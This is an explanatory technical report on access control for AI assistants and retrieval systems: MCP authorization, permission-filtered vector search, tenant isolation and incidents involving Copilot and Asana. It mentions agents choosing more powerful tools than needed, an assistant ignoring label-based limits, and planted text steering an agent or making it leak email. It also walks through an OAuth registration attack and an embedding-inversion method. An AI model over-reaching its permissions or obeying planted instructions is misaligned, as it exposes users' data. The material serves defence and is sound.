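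Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension to MCP, lets an organisation move the decision from individual users to its identity provider, the system that holds staff accounts and handles sign-in. The extension became stable in June 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's announcement, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026).

The process is a form of token exchange. When the clerk signs in to the assistant, the client receives proof of the sign-in from the identity provider. The client then requests the provider's signed statement that this clerk, using this assistant, may reach the billing server. The provider checks the clerk's groups and roles and either signs the statement or refuses. If it signs, the client exchanges the statement for an access token at the billing server's authorization server, and the clerk never sees a consent page.

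This lets the hospital's administrators write one policy for all clerks and keep one record of access decisions. A clerk can't connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. The policy can also stop a grant from growing without limit. In the Python example, the authorization server grants only the scopes in the signed statement, even if the client asks for a larger union.

According to the Model Context Protocol's official documentation, also titled *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, when an administrator revokes an employee's access, the change takes effect immediately across all clients. That is true for new tokens, but a server may keep accepting a token it has already received until it expires. In the Python example, tokens last 300 seconds and the client can't renew one without a new statement from the identity provider. A dismissed clerk could therefore keep access for up to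 five minutes, or longer if the hospital chooses longer-lived tokens.

Users can no longer refuse a connection, though they approve permission prompts so often that this option probably protected them less than it might seem. A more serious drawback is that the extension connects each user to every permitted server at the first login. Every clerk's assistant will be connected to the refund tool, even if the clerk has never needed it. The identity provider has a record of the clerk's role but not of the clerk's current task, so it can enforce R(user) and R(agent) much better than G(task). A mistake in the central policy also affects everyone in the group.

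Support for the extension is still uneven. In the announcement, Okta is the first identity provider, and Anthropic's Claude and the programming tool Visual Studio Code are among the first clients. Atlassian, which makes project-management software, has offered the extension in a private beta and still issues its own scoped tokens after checking the identity provider's statement. According to WorkOS, a vendor of sign-in software, the internet standard behind the signed statement was still a draft in May 2026.

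### What deployed servers do

Many servers use none of these mechanisms. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet and recorded how each one handled credentials.

| Credential required | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
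| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one exposed a company's internal customer database, letting anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers. Fixed keys are better than leaving a server open, but they have no standard way to link a request to a particular user's account, so they often work like service accounts.

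OAuth did not guarantee security either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. Flaws in the automatic registration of new clients with an authorization server affected 96.6% of the servers tested. In a typical case, the authorization server let anybody register a client with any return address. An attacker could register their own address and send the victim a sign-in link. If the victim approved, the one-time code went to the attacker, who could exchange it for a token with the victim's access. The July 2026 specification keeps automatic registration only for compatibility with older systems.

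The 119 servers were not a random sample, because the researchers could test only servers with automatic registration and had to leave out 316 behind strict company access controls. A hospital's internal server would more likely resemble those 316. Of the 119 servers, 81 held a second authorization for a service behind them, such as a user's account at another company. A flaw in such a server's sign-in process can expose that account too.

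In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) scanned the code of 2,562 MCP applications to see what they could do on the machines that run them. They found network functions in 1,438, system functions such as starting other programs in 1,237, and file functions in 613. Applications often need such functions, so having them isn't in itself a security hole. The figures show how much authority a typical application had in the protocol's first year, when most servers ran directly on a user's machine with little or no isolation. OAuth scopes don't limit that authority, because it comes from the account that started the program.

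### Whether a smallest sufficient grant exists

Even if the hospital gets all of this right, there may be no single smallest set of permissions that lets the assistant do its job. For example, a billing system might offer two permissions that include refunds, one that also covers cancelled invoices and another that also covers changes of address. Either is enough for issuing refunds, but each allows something the other doesn't, so neither is contained in the other.

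Xu defines the problem precisely. Let M(s) be the set of operations that permission s authorises. A grant F is a set of permissions, and its footprint is everything that its holder can do:

A(F) = ⋃ M(s), taken over every permission s in F

A task T is a set of operations, and a grant is sufficient for T if T ⊆ A(F). A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant has a footprint strictly inside its own. When a task has several minimal grants with different footprints, none of those footprints contains another, so they form what mathematicians call an antichain.

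Microsoft and Google both publish tables of which permissions authorise which operations, so Xu could count how often a task has no unique minimum set of permissions. In Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office and directory services, this was true of 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks, depending on the type of access. For Google, it was true of 3.2% of tasks built from related operations. Xu attributes the difference to Google's finer scopes. Xu derived the tasks from the structure of the tables rather than from records of real agents, so agents in use may meet the problem more or less often.

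One Microsoft task is to list and create OAuth permission grants. Two permissions are minimal for it:

- `Directory.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 355 endpoints (addresses where a program can request an operation)
- `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 11

Most administrators would sensibly choose the permission that covers 11 endpoints over the one that covers 355. It doesn't count as strictly smaller, though, because it gives the agent access to at least one endpoint that the larger permission doesn't cover. Microsoft's scale of privilege, which runs from 1 to 4, doesn't distinguish between the two permissions, since it puts both at level 4.

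In a lopsided case like this, the lack of a unique minimum is mostly a technicality. Other cases involve a real choice between risks. Xu gives two minimal grants for managing application registrations in Microsoft Graph:

| Grant | Endpoints reached | Endpoints that change something |
|---|---|---|
| `Application.ReadWrite.All` | 243 | 153 |
| `AppRegistration.Create` with `Directory.Read.All` | 297 | 20 |

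An organisation mainly worried about leaks might prefer the grant with fewer endpoints, while one worried about damage would prefer the grant that allows fewer changes. Xu compared pairs of grants on four measures: operations reached, operations that change something, services reached, and access to administrative functions. In 28.7% of the Google pairs, one grant was smaller on at least one measure and the other was smaller on another. The same was true of 15.7% and 23.4% of pairs in the two main types of Microsoft access.

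### Letting a model or a solver choose

Xu also tested how six frontier models choose among grants. For each of 285 Microsoft tasks, Xu gave the models a shuffled list of minimal and larger grants and told them to pick the one that gave the least additional authority. They picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but they picked the grant that reached the fewest operations in only 74.1%. In 22.1%, they picked a grant even though another on the list was at least as small on all four measures and smaller on at least one.

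Part of the difficulty is that a permission's name gives little indication of how much access it allows. In a test that offered only minimal grants, models that saw just the names chose the narrowest grant in 54.6% of cases. When Xu added the number of operations each grant covers, the share rose to 79.9%. An organisation could easily add these counts to its own permission requests.

A model choosing from a list of sufficient grants also has an easier task than an agent choosing tools as it works. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

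Software can make the choice instead. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, wanted to restrict agents in users' accounts without relying on handwritten policies or on a language model to enforce the limits. As Xu describes it, MiniScope works out which scopes contain which others in ten applications. It then solves an integer program, an optimisation problem made up of yes-or-no choices, to find the cheapest sufficient set of scopes, and asks the user to approve the result. The simplest program of this kind looks as follows:

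minimise Σ cₛxₛ, where each xₛ is 0 or 1

subject to: for every operation m in T, Σ xₛ ≥ 1, taken over the scopes s that authorise m

Here xₛ is 1 if the grant includes scope s, and cₛ is the cost assigned to that scope. The condition ensures that each operation in the task has at least one chosen scope that authorises it.

The program's choice depends on the weight given to each permission. If the weight is the number of endpoints a permission reaches, the program selects `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All` over the permission that reaches 355. If the weight is Microsoft's privilege level, both permissions have a weight of 4 and the choice depends on how the solver breaks ties. For application registrations, the program selects `Application.ReadWrite.All` if the weight is the number of all endpoints, and the other grant if it is the number of endpoints that change something. Xu notes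 that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the set with the lowest total weight is unique.

Such a solver also works only if the vendor's table is accurate and the list of operations reflects what the user wants. If planted text has led the model to plan a different task, the solver will find the narrowest grant that covers the attacker's task.

Xu recommends showing all the minimal grants to whoever approves the request. The hospital would do better to have a security administrator choose once for each common type of task than to ask a busy clerk every time. A software vendor can sometimes remove the choice by adding a narrower permission. If two grants each cover the task, a permission limited to their overlap would also cover it and would be smaller than either. In the imaginary billing system, that permission would only allow issuing refunds.

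## Filtering search results by the user's permissions

The billing system checks only one permission for a refund because a refund concerns one invoice, but a search covers the whole corpus. For every question a clerk asks, the software has to find the best matches among the 500 passages the clerk may read and keep the other 9,500 out of the model's context. This requires a current record of who may read each passage, and a search method that applies those permissions without becoming slow or missing relevant text.

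### Attaching permissions to passages

The hospital's letters and price lists come from systems that already have permissions, such as a shared drive. But the software searches a copy, which it keeps in a vector index, a data structure that quickly finds the embeddings nearest to a query. Somebody has to arrange for the permissions to be copied too.

One option is to copy a document's permissions into the index as labels when the document is added. Chen and Taipalus (2026) did this in *Metadata-aware RAG for Enforcing Access Control and Metadata-based Filtering* with 16,412 medical questions and answers from a public collection. Each question-and-answer pair had a type, such as "symptoms" or "treatment", and a small database listed the types that each role may see. The patients' list included four types that make up about 30% of the pairs. When a question arrives, the system looks up the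 user's role, turns the permitted types into a filter and sends it to the vector database with the question's embedding. A language model also classifies the question to narrow the search to relevant types, but the software drops any type that the role may not see. A wrong classification can make the results less relevant but can't widen access.

Labelling was unusually easy here because the collection already had a type for every pair. A hospital's letters usually don't have such a field, so someone has to derive the labels from the shared drive's permissions.

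The other option is to look up permissions at query time. Each passage carries only the identifier of its document, and the software checks with a permission service whether the user may view that document. According to OpenFGA, an application that owns its documents can write each permission to the service as users share files, but if the documents are stored in a system such as Google Drive or SharePoint, a synchronisation program has to copy both the text and the permissions, so the lookup also relies on copied permissions.

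Labels should name groups rather than people because, as with roles, this saves administrative work. Elastic's *RAG & RBAC integration* describes how a company can map once from the groups in its staff directory to roles in the search engine, and then only has to keep the group membership current.

Inherited permissions are harder to handle with labels than with stored relations. A service that stores relations can follow the chain from passage to document to folder at each check, but a labelling program has to work out each passage's permissions in advance and write them on the passage.

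| Change | Names on each passage | Groups on each passage | Relations looked up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk leaves | edit 500 passages | edit one group membership | edit one group membership |
| A letter moves to another folder | edit the letter's passages | edit the letter's passages | edit one relation |
| A folder opens to another group | edit every passage in it | edit every passage in it | add one relation |

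### How long a revoked permission keeps working

A copy of the permissions can be out of date until its next update. If the hospital synchronises every T hours and revocations happen at random times, a revoked permission keeps working for T/2 hours on average and T hours at worst, plus the time the update takes. With a nightly update, clerks can still find a letter all day after a physician removes it from a shared folder at nine in the morning. The "new enemy" problem in Zanzibar is the same fault on a much shorter timescale.

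Delays can also add up. The staff directory may take an hour to pass a change on, the labels may not update until night, and a session may keep using the role it looked up at sign-in. Looking up group membership on each query removes the delay when a clerk leaves, but not when a letter's permissions change.

The hospital can close most of this gap by checking permissions twice. The search uses the copied labels to find the best ten passages, and the software then checks with the source system whether the clerk may still open those documents. This takes at most ten live checks per search. The second check catches permissions revoked since the last update, but it can't recover a passage that the old labels wrongly excluded. Clerks who have just been given access to a document will therefore sometimes have to wait before it appears in their results, which is safer than showing documents to clerks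 who have lost access. If the source system doesn't respond, the assistant has to leave the passage out, so an outage there also makes search results incomplete.

### Nearest-neighbour search in an HNSW graph

The simplest search compares the question's embedding with every passage's embedding. A computer can easily do the 10,000 distance calculations this takes at the hospital, but a company with ten million passages needs something faster. Most such companies use an approximate method that examines only a small part of the index and occasionally misses a close match. According to *Honeybee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2026), the Hierarchical Navigable Small World graph, or HNSW, is one of the most widely adopted of these methods.

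In this graph each passage is a node with links to similar passages. All passages are in the bottom layer, and a random draw determines how many higher layers each one also appears in. Few reach the top, so the upper layers have sparse, long-range links and the bottom layer has dense, short ones. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, describe a search for the k nearest passages roughly as follows:

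1. The search starts at a node in the top layer and moves to whichever neighbour is closest to the question, until no neighbour is closer.
2. It drops to the next layer and continues from the same passage, down to the bottom. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the index size.
3. On the bottom layer it keeps a list of the best candidates found so far. It takes the nearest one it hasn't yet explored, measures the distance to that candidate's neighbours and adds any that are close enough.
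4. When no unexplored candidate can improve the list, it returns the k closest.

The maximum length of the list is the beam width, which is typically five to ten times k. A wider beam takes longer but improves recall, the share of the true k nearest passages that the search finds.

### Filtering after, before or during the search

Filtering after the search is the most common approach, according to OpenFGA. The software retrieves candidates, checks them against the user's permissions in one batch, drops the forbidden ones and gives the rest to the model. This works well for the physicians, who may read everything, but it often leaves nothing for a clerk. If relevance is unrelated to permission, each of the ten nearest passages has a 5% chance of being one the clerk may read. On average 0.5 passages remain, and the chance that none do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

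OpenFGA recommends requesting two to three times as many candidates as the model needs. Filtering 20 to 30 candidates for the clerk would leave only 1 to 1.5 passages on average. Getting ten passages on average would take 200 candidates, and a 95% chance of getting at least ten would take a little over 300.

In practice, relevance and permission are connected. Clerks mostly ask about prices, and most of the passages they are permitted to read are about prices. If 60% of the passages near such a question are permitted, an average of six of the top ten remain after filtering, and an empty result is very unlikely. But a question about a disputed scan is close to the physicians' letters. If only 1% of the passages there are permitted, filtering leaves nothing 90% of the time. A hospital that tests its assistant only on price questions could easily miss this problem.

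Han and colleagues varied the share of questions that resembled passages a role was allowed to read. When questions came from outside a role's own data, a single filtered index found 90% to 93% of the right passages, even though it searched more widely to make up for the filter. Indexes containing only permitted passages still found at least 99%.

Filtering before the search avoids the problem. The software first obtains a list of the documents the user may view and then searches only those. OpenFGA recommends this for users with access to relatively few documents, because the list has to accompany every query. For the clerk's 500 passages, the software doesn't need a graph, since it can compare the question with each passage and get the exact top ten. Han and colleagues found that such a scan was faster than HNSW for sets of up to roughly 2,600 to 3,000 embeddings, depending on the dataset.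 They tested on an Apple desktop chip, so the threshold may differ on a hospital's servers.

A system can also filter during the search by following links only to permitted passages. An ordinary HNSW graph isn't suited to this because it has too few links. If each passage has 16 links and the clerk may read 5% of passages, an average passage has only 0.8 permitted neighbours. The permitted part of the graph then splits into fragments, and the search gets stuck in one of them. A research index called ACORN therefore gives each passage a longer list of neighbours. With twelve times as many links, the average passage would have almost ten permitted neighbours. Another research index, Filtered-DiskANN, adds links between passages with the same label.

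These methods struggle with very narrow permissions. To serve the narrowest role in one of their datasets, Han and colleagues would have had to multiply ACORN's links by 23,810. They instead multiplied them by 12 and used a direct scan for roles that could read less than a twelfth of the data. In the test with varied questions, this version found 94% to 97% of the right passages, while a version that doesn't store the extra links found less than 40%.

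All three approaches keep forbidden text away from the model as long as the software drops it before the model runs, but they differ in speed and recall. Yalamarthi and Pappachan argue that current vector databases don't fully support fine-grained permissions, and that correct enforcement, high recall and low delay trade off against one another.

### What it costs to search past forbidden passages

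Han and colleagues estimate the time for a search of an HNSW index with a simple formula:

C = a log₂ n + b·w + c

Here n is the number of passages in the index, w is the beam width, and c is a fixed overhead. The researchers measured the constants on their own machine. For embeddings of 128 numbers and 16 links per passage, they got a = 0.0821, b = 0.1159 and c = 2.3110.

Keeping the list of candidates in order takes little of the search time. Exploring one candidate requires 2,048 multiplications to measure distances to its neighbours, but only about seven comparisons to update a list of 100. The formula therefore leaves out the logarithm of the beam width, which a textbook analysis would include as a factor to account for the ordering. The formula without the logarithm also matched the measured times slightly better.

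Forbidden passages enter the formula through the beam width. Han and colleagues define an inflation factor for an index and a role:

λ = (passages in the index) / (passages in the index that the role may read), rounded up

For the clerk on the full index, λ = 10,000 / 500 = 20. A beam of 100 would contain only about five permitted passages, so the search needs a beam of 2,000 to include 100 permitted ones. With the constants above, the estimated work rises from 15.0 to 235.2, or about 16 times. Doubling the size of the index adds only 0.08.

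Zhong and colleagues model recall for a given beam width, w. If a user wants k passages and may read a share s of the collection, recall is at first w·s/k and then levels off along an S-shaped curve. For a clerk who may read 5% of passages and wants ten, a beam of 40 gives an estimated recall of 40 × 0.05 / 10, or 20%. The model leaves out any connection between what people ask and what they may read, so it will overestimate recall for the disputed scan and underestimate it for price questions.

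### Storing passages more than once

A hospital can avoid the wide beam by building an index for each role, but it must then store a separate copy of a passage for each role that can read it. Han and colleagues use two measures for this trade-off. Storage amplification is the number of stored passages, including duplicates, divided by the size of the corpus. Query amplification is the average work a search takes divided by the work it would take on an index that contains exactly what the user may read. A single global index has the lowest possible storage amplification, 1, and an index for each role has the lowest possible query amplification, also 1.

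The hospital's corpus has 9,500 passages that only physicians can read and 500 that both physicians and clerks can read. The table applies the cost formula to three ways of storing them, assuming a beam of 100 and the same number of searches by each role.

| Layout | Storage amplification | Physician's search | Clerk's search | Query amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate indexes | 1.00 | 29.6 | 14.6 | 1.5 |
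| One index for everything | 1.00 | 15.0 | 235.2 | 8.4 |
| Full index, plus a copy of the 500 | 1.05 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 1.0 |

With separate indexes and no copied passages, every physician's search has to run twice, once in each index. Copying the shared passages into the physicians' index removes the second search and uses 5% more storage. In practice the software would scan the 500 passages instead of building a graph for them, but the comparison would be much the same.

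For two roles, a separate index for each is clearly the best choice. Organisations with many roles have a harder problem, because separate indexes store each passage once for every role that may read it. This multiplies storage by the average number of roles that may read a passage, which Han and colleagues calculated as 5.3 to 15.1 for datasets with 64 to 87 roles. Zhong and colleagues ran experiments with 100 roles and 1,000 users. Compared with a single index, one index per role needed 3.5 to 7 times the memory, and one index for every combination of roles that some user held needed up to 408 times.

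### Honeybee's overlapping partitions

Honeybee, built by Zhong and colleagues, searches for a good compromise within a memory limit that the administrator sets. It starts with one partition that contains everything. It repeatedly takes the largest partition that serves more than one role and moves some of the roles, with all their documents, to a new partition. At each step it picks the role whose move should give the largest gain in speed for the extra memory. If roles on both sides of a split need the same document, Honeybee stores it in both partitions, so partitions can overlap.

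The system keeps each role's documents together in one partition, because each additional partition means another search. This also makes the problem manageable, since the software only has to distribute 100 roles instead of a million documents. A table lists the partitions to search for each combination of roles. After the search, the system filters the results by permission, merges them and returns the best k.

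The researchers compared Honeybee with a baseline in the PostgreSQL database that searches a single index and then filters the results. They generated four artificial permission structures and searched for the ten nearest passages to each query, with a target recall of 95%.

| Permission structure | Share of documents an average user may read | Memory for role indexes | Honeybee compared with one filtered index |
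|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy of departments | 3.6% | 3.5× | 6 times as fast with 1.4× memory |
| Random | 5.4% | 3.8× | 1.3 times as fast with 1.9× memory |
| Job functions, up to 3 roles each | 12.8% | 7.0× | over twice as fast with about 3× memory |
| Job functions, up to 9 roles each | 28.5% | 7.0× | little to gain |

Honeybee works best when permissions follow a hierarchy. Most documents then belong to few roles, so splitting the index duplicates few of them, whereas almost any split duplicates many if permissions are random. In the last row, users could read so many of the documents that the single index was about as fast as separate role indexes, which used seven times as much memory.

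Honeybee's advantage also grows with the number of results. When retrieving the 100 nearest passages in the departmental hierarchy, it was about 13.5 times as fast as the single index, which needed a beam of more than 3,000, and used only 1.24 times the memory. An assistant that gives its model five or ten passages will see smaller gains, unless it retrieves many candidates for re-ranking.

### VEDA's copies, merges and coordinated search

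Han and colleagues think that keeping each role's documents in one partition wastes opportunities, because roles overlap in more detailed ways. Their system, VEDA, works with smaller units:

1. It divides the corpus into blocks, each containing the passages that exactly the same set of roles may read. In theory 82 roles could produce an astronomical number of blocks, but one dataset with 82 roles had only 757.
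2. It copies blocks into groups whose roles may all read them. These copies use storage but never put a forbidden passage in front of a role. VEDA makes the copies with the highest benefit first, where the benefit is the reduction in average search cost divided by the added storage plus one. It stops when the storage budget runs out or no copy helps.
3. It merges blocks where this lowers the average cost. Merging uses no storage, but some roles then have to search past passages they may not read.
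4. It builds an HNSW graph for each large group and leaves small ones for direct scanning. If a group is mostly forbidden to some role, VEDA uses any remaining storage to give that role a separate copy of its part.

The hospital's table contains examples of both operations. The last layout copies the shared block, and the middle one merges the two blocks.

At query time, VEDA first searches the groups in which the role may read everything. Suppose the tenth-best passage found there is at distance 0.3 from the question. VEDA then searches each mixed group with a normal beam. If the tenth-best candidate in that group, permitted or not, is at distance 0.4, a wider beam would only find passages further away, so VEDA can stop searching that group. It widens the beam by the inflation factor only when the tenth-best candidate is closer than 0.3. This method, which Han and colleagues call coordinated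 search, avoided the wide beam in at least 68% of visits to mixed groups.

The researchers compared the systems on three datasets, with a default limit of 10% extra storage. For searches by a single role, VEDA was on average 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as Honeybee, and 2.2 to 5.6 times as fast as SIEVE, which chooses its indexes from records of past queries. EffVEDA, a simplified version, answered queries nearly as fast as VEDA and planned the layout for a million embeddings in 2 to 4 seconds, compared with 1 to 22 minutes for VEDA.

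VEDA's own designers made these comparisons, again using artificial permissions. VEDA's advantage was largest with small storage budgets, whereas Zhong and colleagues reported Honeybee's best results with 24% to 40% extra storage. The ranking seems plausible, since smaller blocks give VEDA more options, but an organisation shouldn't expect a 40-fold gain.

The two systems also differ when someone revokes a permission. Honeybee checks every result after the search, so it won't return a forbidden passage left over in a partition if the check uses current permissions. VEDA filters only results from mixed groups and returns the rest unchecked. If the hospital revokes the clerks' access to a letter, VEDA could keep returning it to them until someone rebuilds or edits the group. Han and colleagues list revocation among the open problems. Checking the final ten passages against current permissions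 would solve this with little extra computation.

### When a global index is cheaper

Splitting up an index helps only if users can read just a small part of it. For a user who may read 80% of the corpus, the beam needs to be only about 1.25 times as wide, and one search of the global index can easily take less computation than several searches of smaller ones. Han and colleagues therefore added a global index to VEDA and used it for every query that covered more than 80% of the data. Such queries are common when users hold several roles, because their permissions are combined. The global index adds another full copy of the corpus to storage.

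The hospital's physicians can use the global index, since they may read everything in it, and its clerks can use a scan of 500 passages, so the hospital doesn't need Honeybee or VEDA. Those more elaborate systems make sense for an organisation with dozens of overlapping roles and millions of passages.

### Wrong labels and over-shared documents

A filter that applies permissions correctly still returns documents that have been shared too widely. Suppose a ward shares a folder with all staff to distribute a rota, and somebody later saves discharge letters in it. A clerk browsing the shared drive would see the letters only by coming across the folder. But a clerk who asks the assistant about a patient gets that patient's letter because it is the best match, even though nobody has broken a rule.

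Even a low error rate can matter for a role with narrow access. If 1% of the physicians' 9,500 passages are mislabeled "clerks", the clerks can search 95 clinical passages, which would make up 16% of everything their assistant can find. The hospital could look for such errors by signing in as a clerk and searching for diagnoses and drug names.

The system needs a default rule for passages without labels. The hospital could block clerks from all of them, but clerks would then lose access to some harmless price lists until somebody labels them. Microsoft also plans to check the content of documents. According to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails from Cowork* (2026), a planned control will stop Cowork, a Microsoft AI assistant, from using files and emails in its answers if Microsoft's software has already classified them as sensitive, even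 if they have no label. Microsoft expects to release the control in January 2027. Because the classifier may fail to recognise some sensitive text, the control is better suited to catching missed labels than to replacing labelling.

A label also has no effect unless software acts on it. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns administrators that labeling a file "Highly Confidential" does not by itself keep Microsoft's Copilot assistant away from it. They have to check which usage rights the label grants and whether a data loss prevention rule, which restricts where sensitive content may go, applies to Copilot.

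### Copilot and the confidential emails

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails marked as confidential even where companies had set up rules to exclude them. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* dates the discovery to 21 January. The fault affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders but not inboxes. TechRadar points out that sent messages presumably include the threads they reply to, so Copilot may have read incoming text as well. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* places the fault in the chat's "work tab". Microsoft has since fixed it.

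Microsoft told Fox News that the user had written the emails and that nobody gained access to "information they weren't already authorized to see". It said its access controls and data protection policies remained intact, but acknowledged that Copilot was supposed to exclude protected content. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* calls the point about authorisation true but irrelevant, because the companies' rules were about what the AI could process.

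Both are right, but about different permissions. Copilot respected R(user), the user's own permissions, but ignored a limit on R(agent), the assistant's permissions. This is much less serious than showing one employee another's mail, but an organisation may have good reasons to limit what the assistant can read. A summary can end up in a widely read document without the label that protected the original email. An assistant that also reads text from strangers might follow an instruction in that text to send the email's contents elsewhere.

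The labels were correct and the rule existed, but it was not applied to two folders. A hospital that keeps letters, emails and drafts in separate collections could have the same problem if each collection has its own search code. The hospital can test for this by putting a harmless passage with a restricted label in every collection and regularly asking the assistant about it from an account that shouldn't have access to it.

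## Separate indexes, encrypted embeddings and leaks between stores

A filter protects only the searches that pass through it, so the hospital may prefer to give its clerks a separate index. The company that supplies the assistant has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose it serves 40 hospitals. Each hospital is a tenant, meaning a customer on a shared system, and a search at one should never return a letter from another.

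### Four levels of separation between tenants

The supplier can keep the hospitals apart in four ways, from the cheapest to the strictest.

| Level | How it works | One mistake that exposes another hospital | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared index with labels | Each passage carries its hospital's name, and every search filters on it | A search without the filter, or a passage with the wrong label | Almost none |
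| Separate namespaces | Each search names one section of a shared database and covers only that section | Code that supplies the wrong name | Small |
| Separate databases | Each hospital has its own database and login | A login that works on every database | 40 databases to run, back up and upgrade |
| Separate keys and accounts | Each hospital also has its own encryption keys and cloud account | A maintenance tool with access to every account | 40 sets of keys, accounts and bills |

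If a developer forgets the filter on a shared index, every search covers all 40 hospitals, and the assistant still appears to work. A wrong namespace exposes only one other hospital. With separate databases, the same bug sends the search to another hospital's database, which should refuse the login. That protection disappears if the supplier uses the same administrator password for all 40 databases, as developers often do for convenience.

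The vectors take up little room. If an embedding has 1,536 numbers of four bytes each, one hospital's 10,000 passages need about 61 megabytes, and all 40 hospitals need about 2.5 gigabytes, which one modest server could hold. If the supplier instead gives each hospital a server with 2 gigabytes of memory, it pays for 80 gigabytes, and its staff have to repeat each upgrade 40 times.

Separate keys help mainly when someone steals a disk or a backup. An ordinary database decrypts the vectors to search them, so a faulty query to a running system returns readable results whichever key protects the disk. For medical letters, separate databases with separate logins seem a sensible minimum.

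### Asana's MCP server

Asana, which makes project-management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could query their projects through AI assistants. On 4 June it found a bug that could have shown one customer's data to another customer's users. According to Asana's notice to customers, quoted by the security firm UpGuard (2025), the exposed data could include projects, teams and tasks, within the limits of the MCP user's own permissions. Asana said there had been no attack, and UpGuard reports no sign that anyone viewed the data. The bug went unfixed for about a month, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*.

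Asana took the server offline. In the status messages copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), the company called the outage maintenance on 5 June and first mentioned a bug on 16 June, the day it notified customers. It then asked them to check what they had retrieved for other organisations' data and delete any they found, so by then the clean-up depended on the people who had received the data.

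The notice gives no technical cause, so it is hard to say which level of separation would have prevented the exposure. An editor commenting in SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025) attributes it to incomplete enforcement of access control. The MCP server was a new route to data that Asana's main application already served, so the separation between customers had to work on that route too. The hospitals' supplier would face the same risk each time it added a tool or a search page.

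### Recovering text from embeddings

An embedding looks like a meaningless list of numbers, and some organisations let an outside company store their vectors on the assumption that nobody can read them. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that this assumption is wrong. Their attack, an example of embedding inversion, looks for the text x̂ whose embedding is most similar to the stolen embedding e:

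x̂ = arg max cos(φ(x), e), taken over all possible texts x

Here φ is the embedding model and cos is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Trying every text is impossible, so the attack improves a guess step by step:

1. A model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings makes a first guess from e.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the embedding model to get its embedding, ê.
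3. Another model reads the guess, both embeddings and the difference e − ê, and writes a corrected guess.
4. The attacker repeats the last two steps, usually with several candidates at once, and keeps those whose embeddings are closest to e.

The attacker must be able to use the embedding model but doesn't need access to its internal workings. Different texts almost never have the same embedding, so a similarity of exactly 1 also confirms that the guess is right.

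| Text | Embedding model | Recovered exactly | Word overlap (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, about 25 words | GTR-base | 92% | 99 |
| Web pages, about 25 words | OpenAI ada-002 | 61% | 96 |
| Web pages, about 60 words | OpenAI ada-002 | 8% | 84 |
| Clinical notes, about 25 words | GTR-base | 26% | 81 |

The clinical notes contained invented patient names, and the attack recovered 89% of the full names. Its main weakness is longer text. On unfamiliar texts of about 100 words, word overlap fell to between 51 and 65. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main results, confirmed the weakness on longer text, and found that the attack could also recover some difficult passwords. The hospital's passages are probably longer than 25 words, so a thief would get a garbled letter more often than a perfect copy, but a garbled letter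 with the right name and diagnosis is still a serious disclosure.

Newer embedding models still have this problem. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained the same kind of attack on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Training took about 60 hours on five graphics processors. With at most five corrections per text, the attack recovered 47.4% of short health-related prompts and 24.5% of general prompts exactly, ignoring capitalization. The health prompts were questions to a chatbot, often with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", so the 47.4% figure doesn't apply to patient records.

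Some search systems treat each page as an image and store a vector for each small patch, about a thousand per page, rather than one vector per passage. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, trained an image generator to redraw pages from these vectors. The redrawn pages contained 47% of the original words and 45% of the numbers, capitalised words and acronyms. When the researchers used a redrawn page as a search query, the original ranked first among 19,252 pages 98.4% of the time. A hospital that indexes scanned letters this way would be storing vectors that could be turned back into partly readable copies.

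### Defences against inversion

Hiding which embedding model the hospital uses gives little protection. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) finds that each attack it surveys needs either access to the model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings, but commercial embedding models are open to anyone who pays. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a way to translate embeddings from one model's space into another's without matched pairs. In two tests, the translated embedding was closest to the correct text's embedding 99% and 95% of the time.

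Changing the vectors helps more, at least against an attacker who hasn't prepared for the change. In one test by Morris and colleagues, adding a small amount of random noise reduced search quality by 2% and cut the attack's reconstruction score to 13% of its former value, though they offer this only as a defence against naive attacks. Seputis and colleagues found that storing each number in 8 bits, which also saves space, made inversion harder while preserving search quality.

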